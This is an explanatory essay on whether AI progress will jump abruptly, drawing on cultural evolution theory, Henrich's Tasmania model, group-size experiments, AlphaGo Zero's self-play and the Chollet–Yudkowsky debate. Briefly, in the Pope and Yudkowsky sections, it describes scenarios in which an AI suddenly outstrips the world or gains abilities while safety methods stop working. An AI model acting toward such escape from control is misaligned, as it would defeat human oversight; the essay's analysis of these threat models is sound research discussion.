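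Even so, what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be very fast. He defines it as one in which world economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Ngo points out that this is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Ngo's doubts

According to Ngo, Christiano's argument depends on two claims. The first, to which Ngo gave a 50% chance, is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second, to which he gave 30%, is that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. A reader pointed out that if the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, so Ngo should think Christiano's argument probably fails. Ngo replied that he had still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because his post was an objection to an objection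 to one piece of evidence, and it was hard to be sure that the debate was still about the right question.

In the same exchange he explained the disagreement more clearly. Evolution may have taken an odd route to intelligence, or any route might involve a sudden increase in usefulness, because minds just below a certain level get little from culture and minds just above it get a lot. If people bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, Christiano should expect the monkeys to advance more steadily than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting their progress to be about as abrupt.

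One of his reasons is the arithmetic of copying. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners keeps the skill alive for an average of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*) links.

That is 10 links when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. Even if memory and attention improved gradually in a species, the rewards of culture could therefore rise steeply as *p* approached 100%. Ngo gave a 40% chance that advanced cultural skills are not very useful to animals without near-human abilities in other respects. He gave a 45% chance to an explanation closer to Christiano's, that the skills would be useful but selection doesn't favour them directly, and a 15% chance that they are too complex for such animals to acquire.

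The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues gives Ngo's view some support. Most of the simulated species never developed cumulative culture, although knowledge helped individuals survive in every generation. Steady selection for useful knowledge therefore does not guarantee steady progress. Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can keep funding a promising method through years in which it does worse than other methods, whereas a young animal that copies ignorant adults is more likely to die.

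On the second claim, Ngo observes that AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. For instance, many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Christiano could reply that every field overlooks things, yet sharp jumps are rare in the history of technology. But AI also depends on computing power, which has been getting rapidly cheaper. If new ideas mainly help researchers use computing power, an idea discovered ten years late will run on far more powerful computers and have a bigger effect than it would have had on time. If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth will keep progress smooth between new ideas. Ngo suspects that the field has moved from the second situation to the first.

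He adds that developers don't design a network's abilities in detail and may not be able to train directly for the ones they want, so they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow. Those skills could then arrive as abruptly as they did in human evolution, and for a similar reason. A commenter objected that Christiano's point concerns what developers are trying to achieve and doesn't require them to be good at achieving it. As long as they judge each system by its usefulness, usefulness should climb steadily. That seems right for abilities that customers are already paying for, but it is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is testing for.

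### One theory, two forecasts

People who accept cultural evolution theory have used it to support opposite forecasts. Some writers on AI forums take the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues as a reason to expect a jump in AI progress. The simulation's feedback loop took off even though selection favoured useful knowledge throughout, so Christiano can't attribute the human takeoff simply to a change in what selection favoured. These writers suggest that AI systems don't yet learn well enough on their own for copying to be worthwhile. Once they do, each system can build on what others have learned, and progress should accelerate sharply.

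Others start from the cultural intelligence hypothesis and conclude that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence that AI capabilities will jump. Our ancestors at first lacked both knowledge worth copying and the skills to copy it, and the change was so dramatic because they gained the two together. Language models have had an enormous stock of human knowledge available from the start, and their ability to use it has grown gradually. That stock will grow at roughly the human pace until AI systems add substantially to it.

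The two camps agree about the threshold in human history but disagree about whether AI has already passed the equivalent one. On learning from people, the second camp has the better case, since people had produced plenty worth copying before the first language model existed. But that argument doesn't cover what happens when AI systems begin to produce knowledge faster than people do. The stock of knowledge would then no longer be roughly fixed, and the second camp's own reasoning allows for a sudden acceleration.

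### Pope: culture ended a waste that AI training doesn't have

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives a more exact account of why human abilities took off. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. His argument has five steps.

1. An animal learns throughout its life. If its brain makes two small adjustments a second, which Pope considers a conservative estimate, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years.
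2. All that learning disappears when the animal dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes those slightly.
3. Culture lets some of the learning survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 does, that is worth about 120,000 adjustments per generation, compared with a single genetic one. Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.
4. Human power shot up once culture got going, although individual brains had been improving smoothly and continued to do so.
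5. AI training doesn't contain a comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing power on adjusting the weights of one large network, and they keep the weights.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like a form of the same waste. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before, so all the earlier models together used little by comparison. If the increase is tenfold each time, the earlier models used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of the computing power the newest model used. Recovering all of it would be a gain of about 11%, far less than a factor of 100,000.

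Pope also considers training methods that more closely resemble evolution, in which an outer process adjusts the starting point for many inner learners. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for the inner learning as for the outer. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner part and got about the same performance. Pope infers that nobody is likely to build an AI that uses a billion times as much for the inner learning as for the outer, because it would be a terrible use of computers. He compares people who extrapolate from evolution to engineers who fear that their cars will explode because cars from another firm, which used landmines as hubcaps, exploded.

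Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems might come to contribute more to AI research than people do, or might collect useful new training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to cause a smaller jump than culture did in humans, since neither would suddenly make learning many thousands of times faster. He also doubts that AI will become general all at once. Humans became capable in many fields because they expanded what each generation could learn from, and he sees no reason to expect sudden generality in AI without a similar expansion of its training data.

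### Kulveit: the history may be wrong

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argues that Pope misdescribes evolution, because animals passed on what they had learned, or at least some effects of their lives, long before human culture. Parents teach their young or serve as models for them, chemical marks on genes are inherited, and beavers leave their dams behind. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain. He asks why such a large benefit had gone unused if animals already had the equipment for copying.

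Some of these examples are weak. A dam gives young beavers a better place to live without teaching them anything, and mirror neurons can't be sufficient for imitation, since even chimpanzees imitate unfamiliar actions poorly. But Kulveit is right that what animals learn doesn't simply vanish when they die. Homing pigeons improve on routes they learn from other pigeons, and bees can learn a technique from one another that they don't discover alone.

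Pope's factor of 100,000 compares human culture with no transmission at all, so the factor would be smaller if apes were already passing on some of what they learned. If apes passed on one part in a million, for example, and humans passed on one part in 10,000, human culture would be an improvement by a factor of 100. That is still large, but it is small enough that something else might explain much of the human takeoff.

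Kulveit suggests that cultural evolution was a second search process, running across many brains at once. It found things that genetic evolution had missed or could reach only slowly, such as the control of fire, symbolic language and specialised trades. On this account, the crucial event was the start of the search, and a greater capacity to pass on knowledge may have followed from it.

He illustrates the difference with a fantasy in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits exactly can cast a spell that raises their evolutionary fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits for a million years before anyone hit on the right string. Everything would then change within a few generations, although nobody's memory or ability to copy had improved. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of that length, and getting 127 bits right has no effect, so there would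 be no warning.

With real inventions, people can usually get part of the benefit from part of the discovery. A poorly made fire still gives warmth, and a few dozen words are more useful than none. But the example does show that a lack of wasted learning doesn't rule out a jump. Pope's conclusion holds only if he has correctly identified why humans took off, and Kulveit's main claim is that nobody understands this well enough to be sure.

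Kulveit is also sceptical about the last step of Pope's argument. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4 and then opens a new conversation, GPT-4, unlike a person, will not remember the idea. Developers can recover part of this learning by saving notes between conversations or training later models on records of earlier conversations. It is unclear how much is still lost, but this loss is the closest parallel in AI to the waste that Pope describes in animals.

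The forecasts therefore rest on quite different assumptions about what happened to humans and about what carries over to AI.

| Forecast | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A sudden jump, probably in one project (Yudkowsky) | Small changes in design made individual humans far more capable, and similar changes to AI remain to be found |
| Faster growth shared by many (Hanson) | Useful knowledge comes mostly in small pieces, and developers can't keep enough of it secret |
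| Fast but continuous progress (Christiano) | Human progress was abrupt because selection had neglected culture, and developers won't neglect anything as important |
| No jump of the human kind (Pope) | Culture mattered because it saved what individuals had learned, and AI training wastes little by comparison |
| A jump remains possible (Kulveit) | Culture's power came at least partly from what it discovered, and AI could make discoveries of similar importance |

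### Measured progress to late 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two of its publications, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), put the leading system's score at about 126 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The rate of increase nearly doubled around April 2024, to about 15 points a year, and has stayed close to that since.

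METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to picture. A system's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR corrected its method that March, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best system had already reached.

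These figures count against the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2011, in which a small team in a basement builds the first AI that really works and it soon outstrips the world. AI systems became valuable while they still had obvious weaknesses, and large companies improved them over years. Christiano's expectations fit this record better. But progress has also accelerated, and a steady doubling every few months is fast.

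The record can't show whether a jump is still to come. Both measures assess individual systems, and Pope himself thinks that our ancestors' brains improved smoothly before culture transformed what they could do. Intelligence tests given to those ancestors every few thousand years might have shown steady improvement right up to the cultural takeoff. An index could likewise miss a change in how AI systems build on one another's work, or in how much of AI research they do themselves. Christiano also defines takeoff in terms of economic output, and neither points on an index nor hours of work translate directly into output.

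Before Fermi's reactor could sustain a chain reaction, the radiation rose each time his team pulled the control rod out a little further, and then it levelled off. Those readings might have reassured someone who didn't know the theory, but Fermi was tracking *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and had calculated that it would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of how much each advance speeds up the next, and neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon provides one. Without such a measure, anyone who expects a jump can say the threshold lies just beyond the latest system, and steady progress can't prove them wrong.

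## Tasmania: population size and the loss of skills

If technology depends on a population of connected learners, a population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours should lose some of its technology. Tasmania is the best-known possible example. People walked there from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. The Tasmanians then lived in isolation until European explorers arrived.

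In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that the Tasmanians lost some of their most useful skills because of this isolation. He doesn't think they were less intelligent than anyone else. In his mathematical model, everyone has the same ability to learn, but skills can still disappear when too few people learn from one another.

### What disappeared

When Europeans arrived, the whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

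Bone tools are the best evidence that the Tasmanians lost some of their technology, since a short list of tools alone could mean they might never have had the others. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools about 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and none by about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some of these tools to make warm clothing. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their bare skin, while their neighbours in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks.

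The evidence about fishing is more doubtful. Fish bones are common at sites between 8,000 and 5,000 years old but disappear by 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians refused in disgust when Europeans offered them fish. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the early bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich answers that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. He adds that his argument would hold without the fishing evidence.

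Not everything declined. Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer, and their makers began to use stone from further away.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up things they didn't need. Grease may have kept out the cold better than clothing, and people with plenty of seals and seabirds to eat may have had little reason to fish. Henrich tests this idea by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which has a similar climate and lies ten degrees further south. People there also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. A cold, wet coast is therefore unlikely to explain all the Tasmanian losses, though people may still have abandoned particular items for practical reasons.

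### How a population can forget

Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making nets, from one generation to the next. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most become less skilled than that person, but a few become more skilled. Average skill rises if the benefit of having an excellent teacher outweighs the loss in copying, and falls if it doesn't.

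The model has three quantities. *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, α (alpha) is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, and β (beta) is how much the results vary from person to person.

1. Skill in the old generation follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. If the peak is at *a*, the average is at *a* + 0.577β.
2. The best of *N* people will on average have a skill of *a* + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore β ln *N* above the average.
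3. The copies follow a curve of the same shape, with its peak α below the best person's skill. Because of the long upper tail, the average copy is only α − 0.577β below.
4. Subtracting the loss in step 3 from the advantage in step 2 gives

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens at a critical population of

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

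If α is 5 and β is 1, the critical population is about 83. If β falls to 0.5, the critical population rises to about 12,400. Variation has such a large effect because the next generation copies only the best result, and larger mistakes in both directions make it more likely that someone's result is an improvement.

The critical population differs between skills, so a fall in population can make one skill decline while another continues to improve. Suppose the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000 and β is 1 for both an easy skill and a hard one. The average change per generation is then as follows.

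| | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easy skill (α = 5) | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| Hard skill (α = 8) | +0.9 | −0.5 |

This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. He starts from a population of about 4,000 and excludes children and the sex that didn't practise the skill. The lower figure also excludes older people.

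The model may also explain why useful skills didn't come back. In a small population, a gifted person can reinvent a lost technique, but the next generation copies it badly and it is lost again. An older explanation, cultural drift, attributes losses to chance, as when the few people who know a technique all die without passing it on. Henrich objects that chance losses should affect simple skills as well as hard ones, and that people should later have reinvented what they lost.

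Since the formula contains the logarithm of *N*, doubling the population adds only 0.69β to the change in skill, whether it grows from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, but that alone would have little effect. Contact with the mainland must explain most of the difference in skill, and Henrich points out that Fuegian baskets, cradles and clothes resembled those used all along the Chilean coast. The Tiwi, who numbered about 5,500 and lived on two islands with little outside contact, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

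### Do people copy the best?

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and its fit with the evidence. Its first objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Henrich considers this assumption cautious, since skills that decline even when everyone learns from the best teacher will surely decline when people learn from worse ones. But Vaesen and colleagues report that the link between population size and skill disappears in simulations where people copy the majority or learn only from a parent. When people copy at random, the link appears only within a certain range of population sizes. Many field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents.

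Henrich had considered parents. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and a parent otherwise, his formula becomes

change in average skill = *p* × [−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Skills then change more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. This answer is weaker than it looks because *p* also multiplies the loss α, so children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lose as much as other learners do, the whole population suffers the loss and only a fraction *p* benefits from the best teacher. With α at 5, β at 1 and *p* at one half, the critical population rises from 83 to roughly 7,000, assuming the spread of skill stays the same. The critical population may therefore depend heavily on how often people learn from someone other than a parent. Henrich notes that estimates of how much people acquire from their parents range from about 5% to 80%.

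Vaesen and colleagues also question Henrich's assumption about what happens after a skill declines. For example, a group might catch 100 fish a day with nets until disease kills some of its members, and only 90 afterwards. Henrich assumes that the survivors will switch to something easier, such as a hand line, but they might instead practise more, trade for food, or carry on as before because they have fewer people to feed. The formula doesn't determine when a decline will stop, so Henrich needs a further assumption to explain why people whose nets have got worse would give them up entirely.

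Another problem is that Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, whereas other researchers count a tool's parts or consider how the parts depend on one another. Without separate measurements of α and β, researchers can too easily infer that a skill was hard to copy from the fact that it disappeared. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate both numbers by having people learn to make the tools.

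### Population and tools around the world

The anthropologist Dwight Read challenged Henrich's assumptions and evidence in 2006. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2010 study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd as a response. They compared fishing tools on ten islands or island groups in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. The number of kinds ranged from 13 on Malekula, with about 1,100 people, to 71 in Hawaii, with about 275,000. Read then analysed data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and again concluded that population size doesn't predict how complex tools are.

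The link between population size and tools seems to depend on how people get their food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after accounting for the risk of food shortages. An earlier comparison by the group of Mark Collard, who led that study and is also one of the critics who wrote with Vaesen, found the same link among 45 food-producing societies but none among 34 hunter-gatherer societies. The lack of a link among hunter-gatherers is a difficulty for Henrich's argument, because the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers.

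Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied to Vaesen and colleagues in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. One defence is already available in the 2004 paper, where *N* is the number of people who learn from one another rather than the census population. A small band that often meets other bands may belong to a large population of learners. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure contact independently, they can explain any mismatch between the theory and the evidence by supposing that people had more or less contact than the records suggest.

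A smaller toolkit can also be an improvement. In the simulation by Winters and Charbonneau, a society's culture sometimes fit its problems better after the society dropped part of it. Winters and Charbonneau also suggest that writing and new energy sources can affect how much culture a society sustains, independently of its population size.

The evidence for an effect of population size is fairly good among farmers and weak among hunter-gatherers. Tasmania alone can't settle the matter, since it is a single case and Henrich designed the model to explain it.

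### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the number of teachers while holding everything else roughly constant. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues let each learner study the work of one or five people from the previous "generation". In the first experiment, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, only those with five teachers improved. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots, and learners with only one teacher lost the skill more often. The results match both parts of Henrich's theory, improvement and loss. However, learners with five teachers combined what they saw from several of them, so the benefit didn't come only from finding the best one.

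In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar advantage with jigsaw puzzles. Their 80 participants could see either one or three puzzles that earlier participants had worked on.

The results of a larger experiment are disputed. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After a demonstration, players drew either an arrowhead, which was fairly easy, or a fishing net, which was harder. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups produced more effective designs because members copied whatever worked best. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had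 done worse. Since the two teams draw opposite conclusions from the same data, the other experiments are safer evidence that group size matters.

How easily people can copy matters too. In a game described in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players could see exactly how others had made an object, while the rest saw only part of the recipe and had to infer what was missing. This difference strongly affected how much the groups accumulated, as one would expect if a larger α slows progress.

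### When more contact makes a group worse

Larger groups usually bring more contact, but group size and contact can have different effects. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students try to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time from an initial set of six, which allowed 56 combinations. Two of these unlocked new ingredients, A1 and B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 separately led to B2 and B3. To go further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

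Participants played in 24 groups of six, and each player had 72 attempts. In half the groups, everyone saw what the other five had tried after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, these players saw only their partner's work, and after that individuals occasionally visited another pair for three attempts.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected (of 12) | Partly connected (of 12) |
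|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both went on to combine them. The fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 attempts. When someone found a useful ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, and soon nobody was exploring the other line. Separation didn't always help. In three of the partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same line and had nothing to combine.

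Both kinds of group had 432 attempts in total, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. But the game favoured separation, because copying was easy and progress beyond a certain point required both lines. Isolated pairs therefore risked little loss of skill, whereas isolated peoples might lose a great deal. Derex and Boyd expect that some intermediate amount of contact is best outside the laboratory. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reach the same conclusion about how divided a population should be.

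### What changes when the copies are exact

Henrich wrote about people, so applying his formula to machines is only an illustration. A developer can copy a network's weights exactly, so α, the term that causes decline in his model, is zero. As long as someone keeps the file, the network's skills need not be lost as Tasmanian bone tools were.

With α at zero and only one learner, the formula gives a gain of 0.577β per generation, so a single system could improve without a population. This is partly an artifact of the Gumbel curve, whose long upper tail makes the average copy better than the typical one. With a symmetrical curve, a lone learner who accepted every change would on average gain nothing. But a developer can test each new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse, so a single line of systems can still progress.

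However, the gain depends entirely on β. If every copy behaves identically, β is also zero and nothing improves. The copies have to behave differently, for example because they were trained further on different data or make random choices while they work.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of a system each try to improve it and the developer keeps the best result. If their attempts are independent, the formula gives a gain of about 7.5β. If the copies are so similar that their attempts are worth only ten independent ones, the gain falls to about 2.9β. Adding more copies raises the gain slowly, since a million independent attempts would give 14.4β, less than twice as much as a thousand. Doubling the variation among the attempts would double the gain. It is an empirical question how much variety groups of language models have and whether copies of one system should count as several individuals.

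By this reasoning, AI systems that share weights are at risk in the way Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups were, more than in the way the Tasmanians were. They can keep everything they have learned and still stop finding anything new. When a network learns instead from another system's output or from human writing, α may be well above zero, because the network doesn't receive the original's weights.

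Henrich's formula treats improvements as lucky results of copying, and leaves out deliberate design and any understanding of why a tool works. Henrich accepts that individual learning can improve simple skills, but he thinks people soon find the obvious improvements to a tool, leaving those that are hard to work out. That may be true of someone who makes a few canoes in a lifetime, but it is less plausible for a system that can make millions of attempts and find out each time whether it succeeded. Such feedback could make the typical new version better than the one before, which in the model means a negative α. Skill would then rise whatever the size of the population, and a single learner could keep improving for as long as it kept learning from its attempts.

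## Go: a program that surpassed human players without their games

Board games provide fast, exact feedback, and Go is the best-studied example. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. The rules are short, but people have spent thousands of years working out how to play well, passing on what they learned through teachers, proverbs, books and records of games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one program that started from records of human games and another that used none.

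### AlphaGo started by imitating people

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. No computer can check them all, so a program has to judge which moves are worth considering and who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo learned to do both.

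To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It predicted correctly 57% of the time on positions it hadn't seen. A copy of this network then learned by self-play, or playing against versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, and the copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo used move predictions and these estimates to look ahead. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

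AlphaGo's search worked better with moves suggested by the network trained only to imitate people, even though the self-play network was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network favored a single best one. If so, AlphaGo gained useful variation as well as skill from the human games.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

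In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains the training, which repeats six steps.

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability *P* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
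2. Before each move, a search tries 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every point it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average estimate of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P* ÷ (1 + *N*), where *N* is how often the search has already tried the move. If *P* is 0.4, this ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.04 after nine tries, so the search turns to other moves unless the first one is doing well.
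3. The program plays a move that the search tried often. Some random noise, and a weighted lottery for the first 30 moves, keep the games varied.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

   error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *P*,

   where π is the probability that the search gave each move. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at foreseeing the winner, and the second as its own move probabilities approach those of the search. (A further small term discourages large weights.)
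6. After every 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the new version plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. The best version then plays the next 25,000 training games.

The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. The search relies on the network, so it improves as the network does. In the finished program, the network alone was rated 3,055 and the network with search was rated 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

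DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, the second time with a larger network.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

After three hours the program was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred new variations. But it was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that people teach to beginners. People evidently teach Go in only one of several possible orders.

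### What the human games were worth

To compare practice with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network from the first run. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games better, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Predicting experts' moves is therefore a different skill from playing well, because a perfect imitator would also copy the experts' mistakes.

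The comparison is slightly biased against human knowledge, because the imitator learned from amateurs' games on a server and had no chance to improve by practising. AlphaGo Master is a better test, since it used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. That result doesn't prove that human games did harm, because Master also relied on board features that its designers had chosen by hand.

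AlphaGo Zero developed its own knowledge of how to play, but the program that did the learning was a product of human culture. Its makers built in the rules and the fact that a rotated board is equivalent to the original. They borrowed the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search in a preliminary run.

AlphaGo Zero also got more practice in three days than that length of time suggests. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about nine years, so DeepMind must have run many at once. A person who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. By the test proposed for the homing pigeons, in which a lone learner gets as many trials as a whole population, AlphaGo Zero is a fair example of what one learner can do, because it had as much practice as a community of players but stored what it learned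 in one set of weights.

The process contains variation, copying and selection. Random noise varies the moves, each version inherits its predecessor's weights without loss, and the 400-game test eliminates versions that are no better. But the versions are successive states of one learner, and the test between them wasn't necessary. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, updated a single network continuously without the test and played even better. Most of the improvement came from search and feedback within the games. In Henrich's terms, the transmission loss was negative, so improvement didn't require a population.

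### Chollet: intelligence belongs to a situation

Less than six weeks after DeepMind's announcement, François Chollet published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until people are far behind. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length.

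Chollet argues that no mind is intelligent in general. A human brain is specialised for human life, and he doubts that one placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Ability also depends on upbringing. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. If a better brain were enough to gain exceptional power, he reasons, people with exceptional IQs would already have it.

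François Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions: "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". Civilisation already improves its own tools, and he thinks it does so at a steady pace because when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example is science, which in his view has advanced at a constant rate despite exponentially growing investment. He repeats this argument in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, where he accepts that self-improvement is real but expects bottlenecks to prevent an explosion.

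The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in the *New Yorker* in 2021. De Vries quotes him in *Until Its Time Comes* as saying that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation rather than of individuals.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes a person influential, but he thinks science has been speeding up. For instance, physics helps engineers build better computers, and computer simulations help physicists. He adds that a large and fast enough simulated population of average people would also speed up discovery. His argument for faster progress is about civilisation as a whole, so locating intelligence there doesn't by itself imply that progress will be steady.

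In 2017 Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, but he now describes his work as developing "algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction (i.e. general intelligence)". In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared one for. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. By this definition, a single system can be more or less intelligent, which brings him closer to the individual view.

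He also helped create a test of this ability. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles as it plays. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the best systems scored under 1% in the spring of 2026, and Chollet said that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had recorded a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup, though it did not claim that the system was AGI. That is real progress by Chollet's standard, but it doesn't refute his argument about bottlenecks, which concerns how much the outside world limits the speed at which a capable system can improve.

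### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky wrote the reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He first addresses a theorem that Chollet cites to argue that general intelligence does not exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers that the real world has regularities, so it contains only some of those problems, and that methods differ in how many regularities they can learn.

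His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead starts with no opinion and, after *M* heads and *N* tails, gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2).

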